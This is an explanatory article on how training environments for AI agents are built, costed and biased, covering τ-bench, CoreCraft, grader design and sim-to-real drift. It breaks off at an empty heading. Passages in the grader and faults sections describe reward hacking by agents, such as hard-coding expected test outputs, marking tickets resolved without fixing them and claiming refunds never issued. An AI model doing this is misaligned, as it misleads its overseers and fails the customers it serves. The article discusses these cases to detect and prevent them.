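# Human-specified and automatically generated training environments for AI agents, and their drift from reality

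## What a training environment contains and who decides it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions and responding to the results. It may move a robot arm, repair code or answer a shop's customers. Many agents learn these skills by practising in a training environment, which defines what the agent sees, what it can do, what its actions change and how it earns a score. Robots usually practise in physics simulators. Agents that run on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, more often practise in copies of ordinary software, such as a code repository, a spreadsheet program or an airline's booking system.

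Developers build copies of real systems for training because live systems are a poor place for an agent to make mistakes. An agent that learns to handle refunds by trial and error, for example, will grant many wrong ones before it becomes good at the task. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists cost, safety and privacy among the obstacles to training in live systems, and adds that real situations cannot be repeated on demand.

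Agents learn in these environments through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader (which may be a program, a model or a person) scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters so that the actions behind high scores become more likely. Nobody has to supply a worked solution. For language models, a common type of algorithm compares the scores of several attempts at the same task. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the comparison gives the algorithm nothing to learn from, as Barber and Denain explain in a 2026 newsletter for the research organisation Epoch AI, for which they interviewed 18 people in the industry. The classic alternative is to have the model imitate recorded examples. Zhang (2026) points out in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* that a recording captures only one path and leaves out the consequences of other actions the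 agent might have tried.

### A shop with 1,000 orders

In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a small imitation of an online shop in which each part of an environment is easy to pick out. They built it to test customer-service agents, but researchers have since trained agents in the same kind of shop. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) takes 80 training tasks from the retail section of its successor, τ²-bench.

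The shop uses a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the database's contents at any moment are the environment's state. The agent cannot look at the database directly. Its actions are calling 15 tools, seven of which change records (for example, by returning an item or cancelling an order), and writing messages to the customer. Its observations are the tools' outputs, the customer's messages and a written policy with the shop's rules.

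Transitions are the rules by which an action changes the state. The database's transitions are exact because each tool is Python code, so the same return on the same order always has the same effect. The customer is less predictable. A language model plays the part from a script that the agent never sees, and the model's wording varies between runs. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the environment as everything outside the agent, including other people and other agents. This convention is useful for training because an agent that meets only patient, articulate customers will learn to serve only that kind of customer.

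A task adds a starting state and a goal. In one task, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she cannot do both, she will choose whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both figures. The grader multiplies the results of two checks, each worth 0 or 1. The first checks that the final database matches the single correct outcome, in which only the water bottle is returned. The second checks that the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

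Yao and colleagues concede that a full score does not prove good service. An agent that issues the return without asking for confirmation breaks the shop's policy, but the database still ends up correct. In a test, this inflates the result somewhat. In training it is worse, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well, and the agent can learn not to ask. This would be a mild case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted.

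Li and colleagues describe the same parts using the standard formalism, a partially observable Markov decision process. In one common notation, $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the environment from state $s$ to state $s'$, $O(o \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the agent then observes $o$, and $R(s, a)$ is the score. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees $s$ itself, so it has to choose each action from what it has seen and done so far, as the refund agent does.

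The industry uses "environment" more loosely than classical theory does. In the theory, the environment includes the grader and the distribution of starting states, and a task is one starting state. Barber and Denain instead attach the grader to the task, and report that some people call a single container holding one task an "environment". *The Training Grounds* (Lee, 2026) also includes the harness, which is the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, and settings such as the number of turns allowed. This is sensible, because an agent limited to five turns cannot learn the skills open to one allowed 600.

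### What varies, and how often

An agent should be able to serve customers other than Mei Davis, so some features of its training environment can vary from one instance to the next. These features are the environment's free parameters, and $\theta$ (theta) stands for one complete setting of them. In the shop, $\theta$ might specify how many items the order holds, whether it has shipped, how the customer paid and how clearly the customer writes. Fixing all of these produces a level, which is one playable instance of the shop.

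*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) uses $\overline{P}(\theta)$, "P-bar", for the target distribution, which is how often each setting occurs where the agent will work. $P(\theta)$ is how often the setting occurs in training. The two can differ. Suppose one customer in fifty who claims a parcel never arrived is lying, so $\overline{P}$ gives false claims a probability of 0.02. A designer who wants the agent to practise on hard cases might make half of the training claims false, so $P$ gives them a probability of 0.5.

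Whether this does harm depends on what the agent can find out. If the carrier's log shows who is lying, the agent can check it and treat everyone correctly, whatever the frequencies were in training. If no log exists, the agent has to rely on how common lying is, which it learned in an environment with many liars. Jiang and colleagues derive a general result: if $P$ covers every setting that occurs under $\overline{P}$, changed frequencies alter the best behaviour only where the agent's observations leave the setting uncertain. The coverage condition matters because the agent never practises in a setting with $P = 0$.

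$\theta$ is also limited to what somebody thought to vary. If the payment service in the copy never times out, no choice of $\theta$ will make it do so until a designer adds the option. Lee reports that the developers of an agent called Step-DeepResearch added such an option by deliberately making 5 to 10 per cent of tool calls fail during training, and that the agent coped much better with unreliable services afterwards.

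### Four ways to specify the parts

In the oldest method, people write the whole environment. They copy the shop's database tables and tools, draft the policy, invent the customers and work out the correct outcome of each task.

An algorithm can also tune the settings within limits that people chose. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a robot that must pick objects out of a warehouse bin. A programmer knows that the objects' positions vary, but may not know how they typically lie, and could spend a long time listing the awkward piles. So the programmer leaves $\theta$ open and an algorithm fills it in. The simplest algorithm draws settings at random, which is called domain randomisation. Others use the agent's results to find levels with high regret, meaning a large difference between the best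 achievable score and the agent's own. Applied to the shop, such an algorithm could choose the orders and the customers' moods, but could not invent a new tool.

A language model can create a training environment if developers have it write the environment as code. The model drafts the tables, tools, tasks and tests, a computer runs them and returns any error messages, and the model tries again. The result is ordinary software and can still contain bugs. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) produced 3,255 command-line tasks in a similar way, without human annotation.

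The remaining arrangement has no shop software. When the agent calls the refund tool, a learned simulator, which is a model trained to predict what the environment does next, writes the reply that the tool would probably have given. Huang and colleagues judge that this saves money and avoids programming errors but sacrifices realism. Only the model's own consistency ensures that an order refunded in the third turn still counts as refunded in the ninth.

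For the refund agent, the division of labour would typically look like this:

| Part | People write it | An algorithm tunes it | A language model writes it as code | A trained model simulates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations and actions (tools, messages, policy) | People | People | Language model | People list the tools; the simulator writes the replies |
| Transitions (what a refund changes) | People | People; the algorithm may set failure rates | Language model, once, in code | Simulator, afresh at each step |
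| Starting states (orders, customers) | People | Algorithm, within people's limits | Language model | People or a language model sketch them; the simulator fills in the rest |
| Tasks (who wants what) | People | Algorithm, from people's templates | Language model | People or a language model |
| Grader | People | People | Language model, with trial runs as a check | People's rules or a judging model |

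Few real systems fit entirely in one column of the table. Yao and colleagues designed the database tables, tools and policy of their shop by hand, had a language model write the code that filled the database, and corrected the bugs in that code. They wrote the instructions for the customer, which a model plays, but ran an agent on each retail task more than 40 times to find instructions that allowed two outcomes. Environments labelled "automatic" can also depend on human decisions. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trains search agents in fictional worlds that coded rules produce with no person or language model in the pipeline, but people wrote the rules, and the experimenter sets the size of the world and the difficulty of the questions. The table is best read one row at a time, because the grader and starting states of a single environment can come from different sources.

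### A fixed gap and a growing one

However people divide the work, the copy will differ from the shop. The sim-to-real gap is the performance an agent loses when it moves from its training environment to the real system. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define it for an agent with policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing actions) as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

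where $\psi_s$ and $\psi_r$ are the same measure taken in simulation and in reality. An agent that handles 90 per cent of refunds correctly in the copy and 70 per cent in the shop has a gap of 20 points.

Liu and colleagues trace the causes to individual parts of the environment. The real tool list may contain near-duplicates, real services time out, and delay and expense matter to a real shop but don't affect the grader's score. Observations also differ. In one set of tests they cite, GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent when the instructions were in Chinese instead of English. Models in such tests often interpreted the request correctly and picked the right tool, but filled in its fields in the customer's language, which the software could not accept.

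$G$ is zero for an agent that fails everywhere, so a small gap does not imply good performance. $G$ also does not show which part of the environment causes the gap. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) isolates the effect of τ-bench's simulated customers by replacing them with people while keeping the agent, the 165 tasks and the grader the same.

Some mismatches stay the same throughout training. If a copy omits payment timeouts, for example, its builders can find the omission once and repair it. Drift is a mismatch with the target distribution $\overline{P}$ that arises or grows as a generator (the algorithm or model that produces environments, levels or tasks) keeps producing or selecting them without correction from real data. Under drift, the distance between $\overline{P}$ and $P_k$, the training distribution after $k$ rounds, increases with $k$ instead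 of staying constant. An algorithm that favours false claims because the agent handles them badly can raise their share each round. A language model that writes new refund tasks by varying its earlier ones can also cause drift, with each variation slightly further from anything a customer has asked. Inspecting the tasks in the first round therefore reveals little about those in the fifteenth.

*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) generates tasks over fifteen rounds, using the valid tasks from each round as seeds for the next. The process made 37,484 tasks from 639 seeds, and the share that the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro could solve under the strictest criterion fell from 72 to 4 per cent. The paper reports no sign of collapse, and every accepted task comes with a program that proves it solvable. These safeguards protect against broken tasks, but they do not measure drift,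 because the pass rate would fall in the same way whether the tasks had come to resemble difficult real work or had only become stranger.

### Why developers need so many tasks

Developers take these risks because training uses up tasks faster than people can write them. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$, the variance of its pass-or-fail score is $p(1-p)$. Zhang uses this variance to measure how much the agent can still learn from the task. It is highest at $p = 0.5$ and zero at 0 and 1, so a task becomes less useful as the agent masters it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding tasks once the pass rate reaches around 70 per cent. Mechanize, which sells environments and so has a commercial interest in the claim, says a typical training run uses each task perhaps a couple of times.

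τ-bench has 115 retail tasks, and Gandhi and colleagues report that existing benchmarks for command-line work have hundreds of tasks at most. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent across roughly 120,000 environments, about a thousand times the number of retail tasks in τ-bench. Building a task by hand commonly costs hundreds of dollars or more. Varying a task's free parameters closes a little of this gap. *ProgAgent* (2026), for example, turns 215 tasks into 860 by building each at four scales.

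*WorkBorne* (2026) describes producing tasks at scale as the main bottleneck now, ahead of designing agents. *PhantomEnvironments* makes a similar diagnosis. Both papers also present their own methods of producing tasks, which is a reason for some caution about their claims. But Barber and Denain heard much the same from their interviewees, who include staff at the laboratories that buy environments and at the firms that sell them. The interviewees stressed the difficulty of keeping quality up as production grows. One founder said that finding experts to write tasks was not that hard, but managing them and checking their work was.

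## Building environments by hand

A team that builds an environment by hand chooses a kind of work, copies the software people use for it, and writes tasks and graders. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Software engineers build the copy, and people who do the work professionally, such as doctors or lawyers, design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to score an attempt. A second person then tries each task without seeing the answer, and the team runs models on it and fixes any problems before release.

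CoreCraft, a well-documented example from the data company Surge AI, resembles the refund agent's shop. It simulates the customer support desk of a fictional online retailer of computer parts. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and what a model learned there.

### Choosing the work and copying the software

One founder told Barber and Denain that AI laboratories favour work that is valuable and easy to score. Mathematics and coding came first, and demand has since grown for environments based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Another founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to create, but that training on them carries over less well to other skills.

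The team then has to decide how much of the workplace to copy. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues included a record or tool only if it supported varied and difficult tasks. For example, disputes about returns depend on delivery dates, so the copy needs shipping records, but a payroll system would make it larger without adding any support tasks. CoreCraft has 23 tools and over 2,500 records of 14 types. Its builders also kept some flaws of real company systems, including conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and a search tool that returns at most ten results without indicating whether there are more. Each attempt at a task runs in its own container, a self-contained package of software, so a refund in one attempt cannot affect another.

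Copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each, according to Kourabi and Patel. They report that suppliers hire overseas developers to reproduce the interfaces of sites such as Uber Eats, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies, which it can reuse for later models. A faithful copy of a complex product costs much more, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a product like Slack. If such a copy supports 200 tasks, it adds $1,500 to the cost of each. Coding environments are cheaper to set up because the software already exists, and the builder only has to take a code repository as it stood before its developers fixed a bug.

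### Writing the task and its grader

In a CoreCraft task that Surge AI describes, an employee asks about the return status of a customer's workstation. The shop accepts returns for 21 days after delivery, and the date is 1 December. The order lookup tool gives the status as "delivered", with no date. A different tool shows that the parcel arrived on 13 November, so the customer can still return it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash never called the second tool. It apparently took a delivery date from the shipment number, ship-251105-676, and drafted an email telling the customer that the return window had closed on 26 November.

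This task only requires the agent to notice that the record lacks the date the decision depends on, not to know anything obscure. Someone who has worked on a support desk knows that records are often incomplete in this way. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of most tasks at $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software engineering tasks can cost as much as $20,000, but rarely do.

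If the agent has to process the return itself, a program can compare the final database with the correct one, as in τ-bench. An email to a customer has no single correct wording, so CoreCraft's experts write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a language model marks as met or unmet. In training, the reward is the share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s_c$$

Here $C$ is the set of criteria, and $s_c$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. In the published results, a response passes only if it meets every criterion.

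Partial credit can reward a wrong answer. If the rubric for Reaves's task asked whether the email gives a delivery date, gives the last day for returns and says whether she qualifies, Gemini's email would get full marks. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), another paper from Surge AI, recommends that each criterion cover the smallest *meaningful* unit, and that factual criteria contain the answer so that the judging model does not have to recall it. A better criterion for Reaves's email would require it to give 13 November as the delivery date and say that she can still return the machine.

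They also test each criterion before using it. The author grades a sample response by hand and checks that the judging model gives the same verdict, then edits the response so that the correct verdict flips and checks that the model's verdict flips too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judging model marked "his heart" as a violation. The author had to specify that only repeated stressed consonants at the start of words counted. Other criteria fail because they are based on too literal a reading of the request. If someone asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish, a rubric that rewards beginners' vocabulary lists will train the model to ignore context.

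CoreCraft's judging model reads the agent's final response, so an agent could get credit for claiming a refund it never issued, unless a criterion or a separate program checks the database. τ-bench has roughly the opposite weakness, because it checks the messages much more crudely than it checks the database.

### Checking that the task works

The person who writes a task knows the answer, so they have trouble noticing when the instructions leave something out. In a blind solve, a second expert attempts the task with only what the agent will have. If the two experts reach different answers, the task may contain an ambiguous instruction, a missing record or a wrong answer key. When every model fails a task, a successful blind solve shows that the task can be solved. Agreement between the experts is weaker evidence that the task is sound if they share assumptions about customers. For coding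 tasks, a program can do part of the checking by running the tests before and after a known fix.

Next, the team measures how often models pass. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues trained with a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares attempts at the same task, and made 16 attempts at each. In the simplest form of this comparison, attempt $i$ receives an advantage

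$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the group. A positive advantage makes the attempt's actions more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed under a pass-or-fail grader, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 succeed, the average is 1 and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all 16 fail. In both cases the developer has paid for 16 attempts, and the task contributes nothing to the update.

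For a model that passes with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ attempts include both a success and a failure is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.02$, the chance of at least one success is 28 per cent in 16 attempts, 73 per cent in 64 and 92 per cent in 128. This is consistent with what several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, which was a minimum pass rate of around 2 to 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

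One interviewee's suggestion of dropping tasks once the model solves them around 70 per cent of the time needs a different justification. By the $p(1-p)$ measure, a task at 70 per cent still provides 84 per cent of the maximum learning signal, while a task at 2 per cent provides only 8 per cent. Dropping the easy task and keeping the hard one makes sense only in anticipation of later in the run, when the easy task will provide little signal and the hard one will provide more. For the same reason, the mix might include some tasks that the model cannot yet solve.

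Rubrics relax the lower limit, because sixteen failed attempts can still receive different rewards. A response that meets 28 of 30 criteria scores higher than one that meets 15, so the algorithm can compare them.

The team also reads the attempts, repairs the task and runs the models again. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader against reward hacking. CoreCraft's finished package contains the tasks, records, tools and standing instructions for the agent, and its builders kept 150 tasks out of training for testing. Commercial suppliers can sell an environment to one laboratory or to several. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much.

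### The case for expensive tasks

Wasted attempts matter because attempts are long. A model that learns by predicting text can learn from every token (a word or part of one). In reinforcement learning, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out, a model may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets any result.

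Mechanize bases its case for human authorship on the cost of the computing that each task uses in training. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected a single attempt at a task to reach 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, then the price of output from xAI's Grok 4, that attempt costs $7.50. A group of 64 attempts costs $480, and a task used in five training runs consumes $2,400 of computing. If a task priced at only $100 is of low quality, the laboratory saves a little on the purchase but wastes far more running it. Erdil et al. predicted in August 2025 that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, and expected them to move away from procedurally generated tasks and from those that low-paid contractors produce in bulk.

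In an earlier essay from the company, *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) illustrate specialist knowledge with the example of an infrastructure engineer, who has to build systems that withstand faults and attacks and can scale. They argue that coding tools trained mainly against simple test cases fall short of this, and that only specialists working full-time over months can build such standards into an environment. Both essays end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize.

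The $2,400 estimate depends heavily on its inputs. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, the average Mechanize was already seeing, the same calculation gives $480. The calculation also uses the price charged to customers, which includes a profit margin. If the computing costs the laboratory a third of that price, the estimate falls from $2,400 to $800. Erdil and colleagues chose the customer price because the laboratory could have sold the same computing, but that reasoning holds only while the laboratory has buyers for all of its computing.

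A bigger weakness of the argument is that a developer can test a cheap task before committing to it. Sixteen trial attempts at $7.50 each cost $120 and would identify most tasks that the model always passes or always fails. They are much less likely to reveal a grader that an agent will learn to cheat after weeks of training, so the argument is stronger for graders than for tasks in general.

Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard in early 2026 were lower than Mechanize had predicted, though several months of the year remained. Developers were still using tasks in bulk. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub.

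### What the CoreCraft results support

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues trained the open model GLM 4.6 on a single pass through 1,000 CoreCraft tasks. They then tested it on the 150 tasks they had held out and on public benchmarks not used in training, including the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Before training | After training |
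|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, unseen tasks | Support work in the training environment | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL Parallel | Make several tool calls correctly in one turn | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Serve customers of a different simulated shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Complete long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The 4.5-point gain on BFCL Parallel halves the model's errors. The 7.4-point gain on τ²-Bench Retail is useful but less surprising, because that benchmark also simulates a retailer's support desk. Toolathlon gives better evidence of transfer, since its tasks include managing server software and grading coursework. The model solved 19 of its tasks in all three runs, up from 10.

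Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues believe that realistic workflows, varied tasks and expert rubrics contributed to the transfer. Their results show that CoreCraft teaches skills that carry over, but much of the gain might have come from practice with tools in any working environment. Testing this would require training the same model for equally long in a cheaper version of CoreCraft, with generated tasks or cruder rubrics. They leave that comparison to future work. All six authors are at Surge AI, which sells environments and expert labour.

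The evidence on rubrics comes a little closer to comparing human-written with model-written ones. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues trained a small model on about 900 writing and planning prompts with expert rubrics, and the share of criteria it met on unseen prompts rose from 57.9 to 73.4 per cent. It also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, a test of instruction-following that Surge AI helped Meta to build, whereas another team had gained 6.7 points there with model-written rubrics. The two teams used different base models and training methods, so Mehta, Panavas and colleagues call the comparison suggestive. Their own result comes from a single training run. They also cite RubricBench, which found that human rubrics were about 27 points more accurate than model-written ones when the same model did the judging. That is direct evidence of how well the rubrics grade, but not of how much an agent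 learns from them.

In May 2026, Surge AI reported that training in its environments had raised the scores of another model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, by 9.6 points on Toolathlon and 5.3 on τ²-Bench. This makes it less likely that the CoreCraft result was peculiar to GLM 4.6, but we can't tell what a cheaper environment would have achieved by comparing a model before and after training.

Scale AI, another supplier, is more guarded about transfer. Chetan Rane, its head of product for environments, told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but that there are "fundamental limitations" (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026). Suppliers can profit from that view too, because a customer whose agents generalise poorly has to buy more environments.

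### Faults and their signs

Environments built by experts can still have ordinary software bugs, and an agent in training will adapt to a bug as readily as to a real feature of the work. A researcher at a laboratory told Barber and Denain that there are many useless website copies because people let AI tools write them and don't fix the bugs. The visible sign of a buggy copy is an error message that the agent's actions don't explain. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W recommends sorting bad attempts into agent failures and environment failures, and fixing the environment before anything else if its failure rate exceeds 5 per cent. That threshold is a rule of thumb based on years of reading agents' attempts, including work on Google's Gemini models.

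Stale data is harder to spot because the agent appears to be at fault. In one of Auriel W's examples, a sales agent uses an imitation customer database that, under heavy load, returns records from several minutes earlier. The agent acts sensibly on the old information, gets a low score and learns to avoid the correct procedure. The same fault in the refund shop would show an order as open just after the agent had cancelled it. A builder can test for this by writing a value and immediately reading it back while running as many copies of the environment as training will use.

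Agents also find ways around graders that people wrote in good faith. If a coding grader checks only whether the tests pass, the agent can write the expected outputs into the program instead of repairing it. Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that look up a solution online, or find it in later versions of the code that the builder forgot to remove. A support agent whose reward depends on a ticket's status can mark the ticket "resolved" while the customer still has the problem. A high-scoring attempt is suspect if it omits something every honest solution needs, for example if the agent resolved a refund ticket without opening the order. Possible fixes include hiding some of the tests, deleting the later versions of the code, and checking whether the refund was issued.

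Rubrics can be gamed in subtler ways, because a judging model may score long answers higher or accept a response's unsupported claim that it meets a criterion. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues read a sample of responses from before and after training to check for both problems. They found no systematic decline in quality, but did not measure it separately.

Auriel W lists several quieter faults, and each should leave a trace that a builder can look for:

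| Fault | What the agent learns | A sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A slow tool returns a default value when it should report an error | That the action always works, so it never learns to retry | Identical replies that all arrive at the time limit |
| Records from one attempt survive into the next | To repeat or avoid actions that had no bearing on its score | The same actions earn different scores after different tasks |
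| The grader rounds or caps scores | Nothing about the difference between adequate and excellent work | Reviewers can easily rank attempts that have the same score |
| The data has no typing errors or missing fields | To rely on tidy records | A sample of real records looks visibly messier |
| The copy has a button that the real product lacks | To depend on a shortcut | A frequent action has no counterpart in the real product |

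The remaining problem is that it becomes harder to know how task writers work as a supplier takes on more of them, and the trade has been growing fast. According to Rane, reinforcement learning made up more than half of Scale AI's training work in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. A researcher who spoke to Barber and Denain worried about how to make sure that contractors weren't using language models to do the work. If they were, a laboratory could pay for tasks written by experts and receive generated ones.

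A decline in task quality shows up when more tasks in each new batch fail the blind solve, or when one contractor's tasks start to share the same structure and phrasing. A steady acceptance rate is weak evidence of steady quality if the reviewers are also in a hurry. A supplier can test the reviewers by adding tasks with known faults to the queue and counting how many they approve.

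## How designers' choices bias an environment

An environment can be free of bugs and still bias the agent that trains in it. Its builders decide which real tasks to simulate, what the agent can see, when an attempt ends and what earns a reward. Each decision makes some behaviour easy to learn and can rule other behaviour out. A bias here is a consistent push towards behaviour that scores well in the environment but works badly in the real job.

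Environments for training agents to defend computer networks show how this happens. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from 25 specialists from universities, companies and government, who met online in November 2025. In the usual set-up, the agent defends a simulated network against a simulated attacker, sometimes while simulated staff use the machines. At each step, the agent receives a report on the network and picks an action, such as scanning a machine or restoring it to a clean state. A typical grader deducts 2 points when the attacker takes over a machine and 1 point when the agent restores one, and gives 0.1 points when the agent does nothing.

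### The copy and the exercise

Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including how its users and attackers behave. The *modelling gap* comes from turning the network into a learning problem, which means dividing continuous activity into steps and choosing the observations, actions and rewards. Training on a company's live network would remove the virtualisation gap but not the modelling gap, because someone would still have to make those choices.

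This split lets a builder work out what kind of repair a problem needs. In the refund shop, a more faithful copy of the payment service would narrow the virtualisation gap, but it would not fix a grader that doesn't check whether the agent asked for confirmation. The framework is based on the participants' experience and published examples, and Hicks and colleagues do not measure how much each gap reduces performance.

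### Where assumptions enter

Designers have to leave most of the real world out of a training environment. If a simulated network has no simulated employees using it, the agent may learn to stop attackers by blocking traffic that a real company depends on. Designers who prefer tasks that are easy to score would also distort a simulated support desk, giving it many refund requests that each have one correct outcome and few complaints that call for tact.

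The simulator holds the full state of the network, and builders are tempted to pass some of it on to the agent. Workshop participants complained about "magic" observations, such as a field stating whether the attacker controls a machine. An agent trained with this field can learn to wait until it reports a compromise and then react. A real defender has to work out which machines to suspect using only alerts and logs, some of them misleading. Builders also make the opposite mistake of giving the agent less information than a human operator would have. The Cyberwheel environment takes its observations from existing detection tools to keep them realistic.

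The list of actions limits what the agent can learn. If the only remedy on the list is to restore a whole machine, the agent can't learn to stop one malicious program and leave the rest running. A more detailed list would allow this, but the agent would have more combinations to try and would learn more slowly.

Most builders also divide training into episodes, each with a starting state and an end point. If every episode lasts a fixed number of steps, nothing that happens after the last step affects the score. Some attackers enter a network months or years before they act, so an agent trained in short episodes gains nothing by looking for a quiet intruder. Hicks and colleagues warn that this favours short-term wins and want builders to justify their choice of episode length. Many environments also make the attacker and defender take turns, although a real attacker won't wait for the defender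 to respond.

A small detail can make a reward for partial progress favor the wrong behavior. With the typical scores above, suppose the grader deducts the 2 points once, at the moment of the break-in. Restoring the machine then loses another point, while doing nothing earns 0.1, so the best policy is to leave the intruder in place unless the damage is likely to spread. If the grader instead deducts 2 points at every step until the machine is clean, the 1-point penalty for restoring it is almost immediately outweighed by the deductions it prevents. A brief description of the environment might not reveal which version the builder chose.

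The attacker is the main disturbance in these environments, and builders often give it a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy makes bugs easier to find, but an agent that always faces the same attacker learns to counter that attacker and may fail when the strategy changes even slightly. Hicks and colleagues recommend attackers that act partly at random, switch plans or learn alongside the defender.

A definition of success can treat very different outcomes as equal. If it counts only how many machines the attacker controls, a receptionist's laptop matters as much as the server that runs the business. An agent can then score well by protecting the laptops, even if it loses the server.

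### Shaping can help and limit an agent

Some of these choices are meant to make a task easier to learn. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024) calls this *environment shaping* and distinguishes it from building the simulated copy. For a robot that unloads dishwashers, putting several loaded dishwashers into the simulator is part of building the copy, while giving the robot points for moving its hand closer to a plate is shaping.

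They express the designer's aim as an optimisation problem, which in simplified notation is

$$\max_f \; J(\pi_f;\, E_{\text{test}})$$

Here $f$ is the set of changes, $\pi_f$ is the policy the agent learns in the changed environment, and $J$ is the score of that policy in unchanged test environments. This helps separate useful prior knowledge from harmful bias, because a change is useful if training with it improves the agent's performance on the original task.

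Park and colleagues applied this test to three tasks from IsaacGymEnvs, a suite of robot simulations. In these tasks, a robot hand turns an object, a humanoid walks, and a four-legged robot follows commands about speed and direction. They removed one hand-made choice at a time, trained a new agent, and scored it in a version of the task with no shaping. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between robots.

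| Hand-made choice removed | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Rewards for partial progress | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Simplified actions (replaced by raw motor forces) | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Selected observations (replaced by the simulator's full state) | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Ending the episode early after a failure | 0 | 705 | −43 |
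| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Varied goals | 141,155 | no result | −2,516 |

Fourteen of the 17 removals lowered the score, four of them to zero. Without points for partial progress, the robot hand learned nothing, presumably because random movements almost never turn the object to the right position. Park and colleagues write that ending episodes early helped in all three tasks, but the four-legged robot did slightly better without it.

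Test environments also contain their designers' assumptions. The largest gain came from training the robot hand on a single goal, which more than tripled its score, probably because the unshaped test also has a single goal. In use, a hand would have to turn objects to many positions and would need varied practice, but a test with one goal can't measure the benefit of that practice.

The same choice can both speed up learning and limit what the agent learns. The humanoid scores more than ten times as high when an episode ends as soon as its torso drops too low, but it then never practises getting up. Engineers who want it to learn that skill have to add the practice, for example by dropping the humanoid from a height at the start of each episode. Similarly, the agent controlling the robot hand chooses target positions for the joints, and software smooths these before converting them into motor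 forces. This gives the agent fewer useless movements to try, but prevents it from learning any skill that needs a sudden flick.

Hicks and colleagues advise builders of network-defence environments to keep rewards sparse, so that only a few outcomes earn points. They argue that detailed scoring imposes the designer's own ideas about strategy. The robot hand's score of zero seems compatible with this advice because the two tasks start from different positions. A network-defence episode can begin with a clean network, which already counts as success and which the agent has to preserve, whereas the hand has to find success by chance.

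Choices also affect each other. Park and colleagues simulated a designer who improves one part of an environment at a time, with the expert's version of each part available as an option. In all three tasks, this designer could get stuck with a poor combination that no single change would improve. To improve it, the designer had to change at least two parts together, and sometimes four.

A language model had similar trouble. Park and colleagues used Eureka, a method in which the model writes reward code, tests how well agents learn with it, and revises the best version. On the four-legged robot, the human design scored 0.973 out of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.986 when it designed only the rewards, 0.967 with only the observations and 0.982 with only the actions. It scored just 0.196 when it designed rewards and observations together, and it produced no working code when it had to design all three. GPT-4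 is several generations old, and a current model might do much better, but the number of combinations still grows quickly with each part the model has to design.

### Clune's case against hand-made environments

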